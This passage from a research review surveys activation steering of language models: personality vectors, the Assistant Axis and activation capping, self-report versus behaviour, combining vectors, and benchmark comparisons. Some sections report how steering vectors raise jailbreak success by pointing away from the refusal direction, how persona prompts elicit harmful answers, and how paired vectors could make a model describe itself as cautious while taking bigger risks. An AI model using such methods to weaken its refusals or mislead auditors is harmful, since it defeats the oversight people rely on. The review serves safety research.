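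They scored each method by steering towards and away from each trait and having GPT-5.1 rate the answers from 1 to 5:

*score = rating when steered towards the trait + 6 − rating when steered away from it*

A method that raises extraversion to 4.8 and lowers it to 1.5 scores 9.3. The maximum is 10, and a method with no effect scores 6 because its two ratings are equal and cancel. The table compares the vectors' scores, averaged over the five traits, with those of Personality Prompting, an established way of writing personality prompts.

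| Model | Personality Prompting | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.0 | 7.5 |

The vector beat the prompt in 11 of 14 models, and the three exceptions were all Gemma 3 models. The paper reports the largest gain, on Olmo 3.1 32B, as 16%. However, a score of 6 means no effect, and the vector moved the score 2.5 points from there, nearly twice the prompt's 1.3. Combining a prompt with a vector beat either method alone in 13 of the 14 models.

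The comparison favours the vectors somewhat, because the researchers apparently chose the layer and strength on the same scenarios they used for the final test, and didn't tune the prompt similarly. The answers were also short, at most 64 tokens after the opening words "I would". The result shows that PsySET underestimated vectors, but not that they would beat a prompt over a long conversation.

Vectors can also change a model's personality in the middle of a text, which a prompt can't do. While the model wrote an essay about *Finding Nemo*, the researchers switched from a vector for traditionally feminine norms to one for sadism, and then to one for traditionally masculine norms. The father fish, Marlin, became "a master of manipulation and control" for two paragraphs, then set off to rescue his son.

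### Traits that move together

Raising one trait usually changes others too. Blas and colleagues measured how closely the other four traits changed with the target trait as the steering strength increased. The average correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.4 in Qwen3 8B and 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B. Human traits are also correlated. Many psychologists group agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism under "stability", and extraversion and openness under "plasticity", but no model reproduced all of these links.

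*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a method that builds separate vectors for the high and low ends of each Big Five trait and then combines them. This works best if the vectors are independent. Frising and Balcells found little overlap between theirs, but *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work that found the opposite. Even vectors at right angles can affect the same behaviour, because later layers may use both. Developers therefore need to measure the other traits in the text the model generates.

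Some side effects have nothing to do with personality. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards joy, it became easier to jailbreak, refused fewer harmful requests, showed more bias and less awareness of privacy, and was less likely to correct a false claim in a question. Joyful prompts also weakened its safety, so the vector itself was not the cause. Anger made the model's language more toxic but slightly improved its protection of private information, perhaps because angry answers were shorter and more often refusals.

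The Big Five traits had mixed effects that depended on the method. A vector for agreeableness made the model agree with more stereotypes, and one for conscientiousness made it less toxic. Fine-tuning towards neuroticism weakened its resistance to jailbreaks, while prompting for openness improved its awareness of privacy. Most of these effects would be hard to guess in advance, so developers should repeat the safety tests after changing a model's personality.

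Strong trait vectors also damage the text in ways that standard tests don't detect. *Steering at the Source* found that coherence collapsed as the vectors were made stronger, and that it collapsed sooner when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. Yet MMLU scores changed by less than 0.5% for five of the six traits. The damage was smaller when the researchers steered only three attention heads, the parallel units through which a layer draws on earlier tokens. In Qwen2.5 7B these were heads 3, 5 and 28 of layer 20, which contributed most to all the personas. The researchers think adding a vector to the whole residual stream also amplifies information unrelated to the persona.

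### The Assistant as one character among many

A chat model already has a persona before anyone steers it. In pretraining it learns to imitate all kinds of characters, and its developers then train it to play one of them, the helpful Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied where this character sits among the others and how easily a model stops playing it.

The researchers had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, such as jester, oracle and consultant. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different prompts, giving 1,200 answers. A judge model removed the answers that weren't in character, and the researchers averaged the activations from the rest into one vector per role.

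They then used PCA to find the main difference between the roles. In all three models, consultants, evaluators and other roles that resemble the Assistant were at one end, and ghosts, bards and tricksters were at the other. The Assistant itself was almost at the extreme of that first end. They therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average activation in its default persona minus its average activation over all the roles.

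Adding this direction made the models harder to prompt into harmful role-play, while subtracting it made them stop identifying as AI models. When Qwen was prompted to act as an economist and asked where it came from, its normal answer was that Alibaba had developed it. With moderate steering away from the direction, the answer became that it was born in São Paulo. Strong steering away made Llama and Gemma produce mystical, poetic prose.

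Lu and colleagues also used the axis to track a model's persona during a conversation. They had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about whether AI is conscious.

Drift may be less gradual than the word suggests, since the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. In one conversation, Qwen accepted the role of a broker of insider information but returned to the Assistant's usual range after several practical questions. It then refused to help with a fake passport about half the time, although it had complied with earlier unethical requests.

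Coding may not keep a model in character for as long as these results suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed 23 models working as agents in long coding sessions. Some drifted almost immediately and others after dozens of steps, mostly in tone and in how they described themselves. Replacing the earlier conversation with a summary, as coding tools often do to save space, didn't reliably restore the persona.

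Leaving the Assistant persona doesn't always make a model harmful. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen different roles and asked it harmful questions. Roles that moved the model further from the Assistant tended to produce harmful answers more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon was much more harmful.

### Holding the Assistant in place

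Constantly pushing a model towards the Assistant could make it less capable, so Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which pushes only when needed. Despite its name, it works as a floor. The software measures how far the activation lies along the axis, and if it is below a set value, moves it up to that value:

*capped activation = activation + max(0, floor − position on the axis) × axis*

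Suppose the axis is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the floor is 4. An activation of (3, 1) has a position of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, which is 1.4 below the floor. The software adds 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (3.84, 2.12), whose position is 4. An activation with a position of 5 stays as it is.

The researchers tested capping in Qwen and Llama on 1,100 attempts to get harmful answers by giving the model a persona. Without capping, such attempts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. Capping eight of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% according to the paper, and by roughly 50% according to Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. Scores for instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed.

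This is a large improvement for such a simple method, but even if the lowest success rate fell by 60%, about a quarter of the attempts would still succeed. The researchers also seem to have chosen the layers and the floor using the same tests, so the gain may be smaller on new tests.

Capping also helped in conversations where nobody was trying to misuse the model. When a simulated user became convinced that they were awakening an AI, the uncapped Qwen told them, "You're touching the edges of something real." Given the same messages, the capped Qwen answered more cautiously. The capped models also encouraged distressed users to seek support from other people, while the uncapped ones encouraged their isolation.

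Capping probably acts more often than Anthropic implies. Anthropic describes it as a light intervention that acts only when activations leave their normal range, but the floor that worked best was close to the Assistant's average position, so many activations in ordinary answers must fall below it. Requests to write in a particular author's voice also move models away from the Assistant. None of the four benchmarks measured creative writing, so capping could make a model's creative writing duller without affecting its scores.

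Another problem is that the axis can differ between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the extraction in Qwen3 32B in 31 languages. The cosine similarity between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Two separate extractions in Swahili had a similarity of 0.89, so noise explains little of the difference. In all 30 other languages, the model's average default activation was below the floor set for English. A developer who used that floor everywhere would therefore constantly push the model in Swahili, even when it was behaving normally. Yoo and colleagues didn't test how this affects the answers.

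Finally, a model's behavior can change without movement along the axis being the cause. *Social Priors* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 32B on descriptions of how AI users behave, which changed how much it trusted users. The training also moved the model away from the Assistant persona, but capping, which can hold a model near that persona, left its new beliefs almost unchanged.

### Self-description and behaviour

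A trait like flattery consists of what the model writes, so steering has worked if its answers are less flattering. Other traits matter because they affect the model's decisions. A bank that steers its assistant to be cautious wants it to take fewer risks with money, not just describe itself as careful. Most personality tests can't distinguish cautious decisions from a cautious self-description. Even in the scenarios that Blas and colleagues used, the model only reports what it would do.

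Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built steering vectors in nine ways and added them to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models filled in two questionnaires, one on the Big Five personality traits and one on risky activities. They also played two games, in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for growing rewards but can lose everything by going too far.

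The nine methods fall into four groups based on what the researchers used to build the vector. The table gives each group's median effect, measured against the usual variation between random vectors. The researchers counted only effects above 3.5 as real.

| Source of the vector | Effect on choices in the games | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
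| Big Five profile of a risk-taker | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Instructions to take risks in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |

The five methods in the first two rows passed the threshold in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests and none of 40 game tests. They made the models describe themselves as risk-takers but didn't make them take more risks in the games. Raising the steering strength didn't help. Prompts gave a similar ranking of methods.

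Vectors built from game instructions seemed to affect both games, but mostly because the instructions contained phrases such as "as many cards as possible". When the researchers removed the directions for large quantities and similar cues from these vectors, only 32% of the effect remained. Vectors built from the model's own choices were much more powerful, but they kept only 7% of their effect in the other game. None of the nine methods found a general willingness to take risks that could be increased or decreased.

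Since the two kinds of vector pointed in almost unrelated directions, the researchers could combine them. Adding both with the same sign moved choices and self-descriptions together in 91% of cases. Reversing the self-description vector moved them in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Someone with access to a model's activations could therefore make it sound more cautious while it takes bigger risks, which would mislead an auditor who relied on questionnaires.

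The study covers one trait, mid-size models and single decisions, so the results might differ for larger models or longer tasks. It is still good evidence against judging a personality vector by a questionnaire. A developer who cares about decisions should test those decisions, and will probably get better results by building the vector from examples of them.

### Default values and prompted values

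A model may express a human value by default or because a prompt tells it to. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) compared the two for the ten values in Schwartz's theory. They collected answers to about 26,000 questions from real conversations, once with no system prompt and once with a prompt naming a value. For each value, they computed a default vector and a prompted vector by taking the difference of means, within each set, between answers that expressed the value and answers that didn't.

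The two vectors partly overlapped. To study the parts that didn't, the researchers removed from each vector the component that pointed along the other. They then steered Qwen2.5 7B and measured the average rise in its scores across the ten values and five languages.

| Vector | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Written answers, 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Default | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
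| Default, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Han and colleagues conclude that prompted vectors steer more strongly, but nearly all of the advantage appears on the questionnaire. In written answers, the two kinds of vector had almost the same effect, and that effect was much smaller relative to the scale.

The default vectors produced more varied text than the prompted ones. When steered towards achievement, the model often used words such as "work" and "project" with the default vector, and "achievement" and "goals" with the prompted one. The part found only in the prompted vectors strengthened instruction-following in general, even in jailbreak tests unrelated to the value. Persona vectors also come from contrasting system prompts, so they probably encode some general instruction-following as well as the trait.

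## Which kinds of behaviour can be controlled?

A method can succeed with one target and fail with another. For example, the vectors that made models describe themselves as risk-takers did not change the models' choices in games. Most papers test their own method on their own targets, which makes it hard to tell whether a good result comes from a good method or an easy target. Three studies avoid this by applying the same methods to many kinds of target.

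### From a general aim to exact words

SteerEval, the benchmark from *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, specifies its targets at three levels of detail: what to express, how to express it, and which exact words to use.

| Domain | What to express | How to express it | Exact words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | Autonomy | As self-directed choice | "self-authored" |
| Sentiment | High enthusiasm | With celebratory emphasis | "hooray" |
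| Language features | More redundancy | By paraphrasing at once | "(i.e.," |

The benchmark has eight targets for each domain and level, or 72 in all, with 70 pairs of example answers per target. GPT-4.1 mini graded the steered answers from 0 to 4 on match to the target, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, averaged here over the three domains.

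| Model | Method | What | How | Exact words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| | Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| | RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Prompt | 2.75 | 2.84 | 3.11 |
| | Difference of means | 2.69 | 2.70 | 0.14 |
| | RePS | 2.79 | 2.74 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt | 2.85 | 3.12 | 2.72 |
| | Difference of means | 2.68 | 2.83 | 0.16 |
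| | RePS | 2.87 | 2.78 | 1.00 |

For a general aim, a simple vector works about as well as a prompt. The paper describes control as weakening at each finer level, but difference of means loses little or nothing when the target also specifies how to express the aim. It almost completely fails on exact words, scoring barely more than the unsteered models (0.06 to 0.07). The paper's text gives lower averages for Gemma than its detailed results (difference of means falls from 2.76 to 0.07 and RePS from 2.94 to 1.72), but the pattern is the same.

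Steering more strongly made the answers worse, and the required word often still didn't appear. This is probably because "hooray" has to appear once, in a suitable place, while the vector pushes every token equally. A constant push is better suited to enthusiasm, which can be present throughout an answer. RePS, which trains its vector on preferences between answers, does better on exact words but is still far worse than prompting.

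RePS beat prompting on some personality targets. When the target specified how to express a trait, RePS scored 3.48 on Gemma, against 3.21 for a plain prompt and 3.27 for a prompt with three examples. Excluding targets that specified exact words, RePS beat the plain prompt in five of the six personality tests across the three models. However, the prompt with three examples won five of the six, and RePS had trained on 70 pairs.

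*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness with 150 other targets on three small models. Difference-of-means vectors succeeded in 9% to 12% of attempts to control surface features, such as emojis or capital letters, and in 20% to 30% of attempts to control personas, topics or discourse behaviours such as asking a clarifying question. These rates appear to include attempts at steering strengths that were much too low or too high, so a tuned vector should do better.

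The range of steering strengths that worked also varied widely between targets. To find a good strength efficiently, Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the model's activations on the first six tokens. By testing only the strengths it ranked highest, they found about 98% as many successes as by generating full answers at every strength, while generating 11% as much text.

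However, steering can control surface features to some extent. Heyman and Vandeputte tested their gated method, PSR, on 12 types of formatting instruction in four models. With a trained vector of constant strength at one layer, the models followed the instructions 14% of the time on average, barely more than the 10% without steering. Adding the gate, which lets the strength vary by token, raised this to 62%, compared with 72% for prompting. This supports the idea that timing matters, but constant vectors in all layers reached 55%, perhaps because later layers can redirect the steering effect to the right tokens.

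Five of the 12 types also require a detail that changes from one request to the next, such as the number of sections. A single vector for "use several sections" cannot specify whether the user wants two or three. On the other seven types, the all-layer version of PSR beat prompting in three of the four models.

### Traits, characters and real people

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours. They built difference-of-means vectors for Llama 3.1 8B from 200 examples per behaviour and added them at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the answers showed each behaviour, from 0 to 100.

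| Kind of target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits (the Big Five) | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

A fifth group, style and formatting, gave mixed results. Steering produced double spacing fairly reliably but often did worse than prompting on capital letters.

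Steering scored high for personality, but its answers were often poor. Across all targets, they averaged 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 80 for prompting, and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88. The steered model often ignored the user's question and just displayed the trait. Poor text may even have raised some scores. Steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination, but a judge could easily mistake a confused answer for a hallucinated one.

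Bas and Novak explain the differences by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. In their view, a vector can shift how a model talks, but it can't supply the facts and vocabulary needed to play Marie Curie. The results for public figures fit this explanation, but it is less clear whether the results for character types do, because of the study's own test of steering strengths.

In that test, the researchers varied the strength from 1 to 20. Character types and style reached the highest peak scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviour peaked lower and declined sooner. In the main comparison, however, character types scored 24 points lower than personality traits. They should have scored higher if that comparison had used the best strength for every target, but the paper does not state which strengths it used. The paper's averages for relevance and coherence probably include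 strengths too high for practical use, since both measures fell towards zero as the strength increased.

The low score for character types may therefore reflect poor tuning rather than missing knowledge. The result for public figures is more reliable because they did worst in both experiments.

Even for public figures, the difficulty seems to be getting the vector to bring out the model's knowledge, rather than a lack of knowledge. A short prompt was enough for a score of 89.1, so the model evidently has some knowledge of Marie Curie. A name in the prompt passes through every layer, and every later token can draw on it. A vector added at layer 15 comes too late to help the earlier layers retrieve a fact. The same vector is also added at every token, while "radium" belongs only in certain sentences. Bas and Novak acknowledge that other layers might work better for some targets.

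*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a more precise test. If the residual stream doesn't yet represent a concept at a given layer, no steering method can work there. If the concept is already aligned with the model's output, difference of means should work. A measure of this alignment predicted the effect of steering on 24 families of simple concepts, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Measuring it for the concept of Marie Curie at several layers could help distinguish a bad layer from a target with no usable direction.

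In the 50-behaviour study, the gap between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with steering success (−0.05). Braun's separability measure was a more useful predictor, perhaps because it also accounts for the spread within each group.

### Moving a style to a new task

A writing assistant has to keep a user's preferred style when the task changes. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested whether steering vectors can do this, using 36 stylistic preferences on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They built each vector from answers to general questions, such as what makes good coffee. Using the same kind of question, they then chose the layer and strength that gave the strongest style while keeping average coherence at 75 or more out of 100.

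Six preferences were among the ten easiest to steer in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. The ten hardest in both included rhymes, screenplays, tweets, question-and-answer format, conditional sentences and third-person narration. The easy styles mostly resemble the models' usual writing or affect the whole answer. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, so a constant push has the same disadvantage as with "hooray".

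Some preferences were easier to steer in one model than in the other. Emojis worked very well in Qwen but not in Llama, and the reverse was true for onomatopoeia. When steering failed, Qwen's output was more often incoherent, while Llama's more often lacked the intended style.

The researchers then used the vectors to write 125 summaries and 100 emails. Many styles became weaker, especially in summaries, perhaps because summaries are usually impersonal. Second-person narration and headings transferred poorly in both models. Tweet style became much stronger, probably because a short summary already looks something like a tweet.

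Part of the change may come from the scoring, since GPT-4.1 mini scored answers to the general questions from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. A fairer test would use the same judge for both. Still, the styles did not all change in the same direction, so a developer should tune a style vector on the task that users will give the model.

Steering with labelled features can have a more serious side effect. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) steered 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models towards various styles while they answered MMLU knowledge questions. Emotional and creative styles became much stronger, but accuracy collapsed. For concise, diplomatic and persuasive styles, accuracy on the smaller model stayed within 5 to 10 points of normal, but steering added little because the answers already showed these styles. A comparison with prompting for the same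 styles suggested that the intervention, rather than the style, was the main cause of the damage.

### Several vectors at once

Users often want more than one thing, such as a formal email with short sentences. Subbiah and colleagues tried four ways of combining vectors:

- **Different layers** applies each vector at its own layer and full strength. If both vectors have the same best layer, one moves down a layer.
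- **Orthogonalised** removes from one vector the part that points along the other, then adds both at full strength.
- **Tuned mean** averages the two scaled vectors, so each gets half its usual strength.
- **Unit norm** scales both vectors to length 1, averages them and applies a single shared strength.

The table shows results for pairs of styles. A single vector gave an average style score of about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama.

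| Method | Qwen style | Qwen coherence | Llama style | Llama coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different layers | 50 | 41 | 53 | 48 |
| Orthogonalised | 47 | 37 | 57 | 56 |
| Tuned mean | 45 | 48 | 52 | 65 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 37 | 97 | 46 | 95 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56 | 76 | 49 | 88 |

Every method weakened the styles by at least 15 points, and only unit norm kept average coherence above 75. The orthogonalised and tuned-mean methods switch to different layers when the two vectors work best at different layers, so the first three rows partly test the same thing.

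On summaries and emails with four vectors, most methods produced no net expression of the requested styles or even a negative score. Under unit norm, coherence rose with the number of vectors, but possibly only because the steering was weaker. If four vectors of length 1 are at right angles, their average is half as long as a single vector and gives each style a quarter of the strength it would have alone. The researchers suggest raising the shared strength as the number of vectors grows, but that requires new tuning for each combination.

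Vectors also interfere when they overlap. If the vector for sycophancy is (4, 0) and the one for warmth is (3, 3), adding warmth also moves the activation 3 units towards sycophancy. Orthogonalising the warmth vector against the sycophancy vector changes it to (0, 3). This prevents the shift but may also remove something that made the answers warm. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) develops this approach for cases with strong overlap. In one example, the vectors for coordination and power had a correlation of 0.87.

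Adding vectors of unequal length also causes problems. *ORBIT* (2026) shows that the longest vector can dominate the sum, and that a different trait may dominate at each layer. It replaces addition with a joint rotation, which keeps the activation's length unchanged.

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports better results from adding vectors. Vectors for the output language worked reliably with vectors for behaviours such as jailbreaking when each had a suitable layer and strength. Vectors combined better when they were closer to right angles to each other. Language and behaviour may be unusually easy to combine, because a model can give the same reply in French or English, whereas two writing styles often require conflicting word choices.

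Steering one behaviour can affect another even when their vectors are at right angles. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the side effects. Steering towards one behaviour sometimes strengthened a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. Cosine similarity can't explain this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions.

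Scores are easier to combine. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) uses a small statistical model to predict how a text might continue and estimate the probability that the finished text will have a desired property. For two properties, it multiplies the probabilities, which discourages sacrificing one property for the other. A text that scores 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.09, while one that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.25. The paper uses this method to make text from GPT-2 Large both political and non-toxic. The method assumes that the two properties are independent once the text is known, and GPT-2 is a very old model.

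### Matching targets to approaches

TRACE also imitated 76 characters after about three seconds of training for each. In GPT-2 Large, it beat prompting on most of them, but a classifier judged only how typical the text was of the character, not whether it was factually correct. In one example, Gemma 2B was supposed to answer as Thor but talked about Loki and Odin, using the right vocabulary without really taking on the character.

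Scoring possible sentences can work better when the target is a decision. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026), a model writes several candidates for each sentence. A small network uses the model's activations to estimate how likely each candidate is to lead to the target behaviour, and the software keeps the best one. In a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, this reduced the share of answers that sided with users who were in the wrong from 70% to 14%, although 8% of the steered answers had an unusable format.

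A classifier trained only on final answers was poor at predicting the decision during earlier reasoning. This may explain some failures of ordinary vectors, which usually come from finished answers. But in Qwen3 14B, selecting between candidate sentences reduced the success of prompt injections (instructions hidden in the input) only from 79% to 73%. Selection can't change much if nearly all the candidates lead to the same decision.

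The final table compares the evidence for each kind of target. The scales and models differ, so only numbers from the same source are directly comparable. A dash means that these studies include no direct test. For topics, Yang and colleagues found that any activation method that expressed 500 named concepts more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. For whole answers, a score can represent preferences that a fixed vector can't.

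| Target | Prompt | Scoring function | Steering vector | Labelled feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | SteerEval: 2.7–3.1 out of 4 | Weng and colleagues cite earlier methods for required keywords | SteerEval: about 0.1 for difference of means, 1.0–1.9 for RePS | – |
| Style | Heyman and Vandeputte: 62–86% of format instructions followed | Weng and colleagues: toxicity cut from 0.36 to 0.19 in Gemma 2B | Subbiah and colleagues: good for formal tone, poor for rhyme | *Mind the Performance Gap*: strong emotional style, large loss of accuracy |
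| Topic | AxBench: 0.73–1.08 out of 2 | Weng and colleagues: political text from GPT-2 Large | Heyman and Vandeputte: 0.87–1.12 with PSR in all layers; 0.18–0.32 for difference of means in AxBench | AxBench: 0.15–0.19; Arad and colleagues: about 0.5 for selected features |
| Trait | Bas and Novak: 87.9 out of 100 | Kortukov and colleagues: sycophancy cut from 70% to 14% | Bas and Novak: 90.8, with poor relevance across the study | *Scaling Monosemanticity*: one example of flattery |
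| Identity with facts | Bas and Novak: 89.1 out of 100 | Weng and colleagues: typical vocabulary for 76 characters, facts untested | Bas and Novak: 51.4 | – |
| Preference over whole answers | – | Liu, Zhou and colleagues: win rate up from 19.5% to 26.5% in Mistral 7B, with token and block scores combined | – | – |

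## How do the approaches compare in direct tests?

The results in the table above come from different models, targets and judges, so they can't show which approach is best. The broadest direct test so far is SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026. It compares 23 methods on the same 500 concepts and two models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Nineteen of the methods change activations, from difference of means to the gated method PSR. The other four are LoRA, ordinary fine-tuning and two kinds of prompt. SteerScope tests ordinary fine-tuning on only 20 concepts to save computing time.

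SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures how strongly the answers express the target concept, on a scale from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects: relevance, fluency, language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, following precise instructions, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The last three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how many training examples the method needs, and how much the result depends on which examples the developer picks.

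### Curves instead of single settings

If one method scores 1.0 for the concept with little damage and another scores 1.3 with more, we can't tell which is better, because the second might do less damage than the first if its strength were reduced until it also scored 1.0. Yang and colleagues therefore ran most of the adjustable methods at 14 strengths and plotted expression of the concept against damage. One method clearly beats another only if it expresses the concept more strongly and does less damage. Prompts and LoRA had no strength setting in this test, so each is a single point on the plot.

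The side-effect score is the average loss across the eleven metrics, with each loss divided by its metric's range. A fall in fluency from 1.8 to 1.6 on the two-point scale counts as 0.1, as does a rise in harmful compliance from 5% to 15%.

On both models, any activation method that raised expression of the concept more than prompting did also had larger combined side effects. A-PSR, the version of PSR that acts in all layers, came closest to outperforming prompting. On the 9B model, it raised expression of the concept by 1.30 points, with an average degradation of 0.12, or 12% of each metric's range. On the 2B model, the figures were 1.20 and 0.11.

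Prompting isn't better at everything. The next table shows gains over the unsteered model on English instructions for 50 of the concepts. "Overall" is the overall score that AxBench introduced. "Retention" is the share of the overall gain that remains in other languages.

| Method | 2B: concept | 2B: overall | 2B: retention | 9B: concept | 9B: overall | 9B: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
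| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| One blunt prompt for all concepts | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1.45 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.41 | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.88 |

A-PSR has the highest overall gain on both models. It loses this advantage only when the comparison counts side effects that the overall gain doesn't include, which is a good reason to measure them.

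The blunt prompt is an instruction that the model must include the concept even if the answer makes no sense. On the 9B model, it produced slightly more of the concept than A-PSR did, so a user can also get strong expression by rewording the prompt. But relevance fell by 0.51 points, compared with 0.20 for A-PSR and 0.04 for the prompts that another model had written for each concept.

Activation methods that train their intervention generally did better than those that take a direction from averages or from a sparse autoencoder. At low strengths, some methods also improved a few of the other metrics. On the 2B model, for example, certain vectors slightly raised scores on knowledge questions. Reversing these vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the gain depended on their direction and not just on the small disturbance they caused.

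### How far the result reaches

Few developers care equally about all eleven metrics, but the result depends little on the equal weighting. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. When every set was equally likely, prompting remained unbeaten in 99.8% of draws on the 2B model and 99.9% on the 9B model. When they favoured sets that put nearly all the weight on a few metrics, the figures fell to 89% and 92%.

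An average can still hide a serious failure. If steering made a model comply with 60% more of the harmful requests and changed nothing else, the combined score would be only 0.05. Reweighting also can't account for behavior that nobody measured. The judged answers were at most 128 tokens long, so they provide little evidence about whether a steered model invents facts in a long summary or loses its persona over a conversation.

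The models are a bigger limitation. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and even the larger model is small by current standards. Prompting improves with model size, but in the table above A-PSR improves too, and its lead in overall gain grows from 0.10 to 0.15. Two sizes of one model aren't enough to predict what would happen in a frontier model. The single-layer methods also all acted at layer 20, which is proportionally much later in the 2B model than in the 9B model and may not suit every method.

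GPT-4o-mini was the judge for expression, relevance and fluency. In an earlier check for AxBench, five people each rated 30 steered answers. Their ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.58 with the judge's. The judge's ratings therefore match people's about as well as people's match one another's, which isn't very well. Most of the other metrics have fixed correct answers or automatic checks, so the judge's errors affect the expression scores more than the combined measure of side effects.

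### New languages and fewer examples

Yang and colleagues measured retention by building each intervention from English data and testing it on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They compared each steered answer with the unsteered model's answer in the same language, because the model may be worse at Korean, for example, even without steering.

On the 2B model, prompting kept all of its overall gain in the other languages (1.00), LoRA kept 0.92 and difference of means only 0.46. The difference-of-means vector raised expression of the concept by 0.31 points in both English and the other languages, but the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61 points and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. A developer who measured only expression of the concept would miss this decline.

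On the 9B model, difference of means retained 0.88, and A-PSR did slightly better than prompting. The weakness on the smaller model may therefore come from its size or from the late layer, so it does not show that vectors in general fail to transfer between languages.

Prompting has a clearer advantage when examples are scarce. The main tests used 144 labelled answers per concept. With only 24, A-PSR's overall gain on the 9B model was 0.91 and LoRA's was 0.09, compared with 1.06 for the prompts, which need no labelled answers. Difference of means and HyperSteer, which generates vectors from descriptions, kept a larger share of their effect with few examples, though difference of means had a smaller effect to begin with.

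### Side effects on safety

A steering vector can weaken a model's safety even when it was built for a trait unrelated to safety. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) built CAA vectors for various traits and tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on harmful requests. Steering alone usually changed the success rate of these requests by less than 15 percentage points. When combined with simple jailbreaks, some vectors raised it by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50.

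The angle between a trait's vector and the model's refusal direction predicted the trait's effect on safety much more reliably than the trait's meaning did. The refusal direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. In five of the six models, the correlation between a vector's alignment with this direction and the change in jailbreak success was between −0.92 and −0.95, so vectors that pointed away from refusal made the model less safe. The smallest model did not show this pattern. Removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction reduced the vector's effect on safety.

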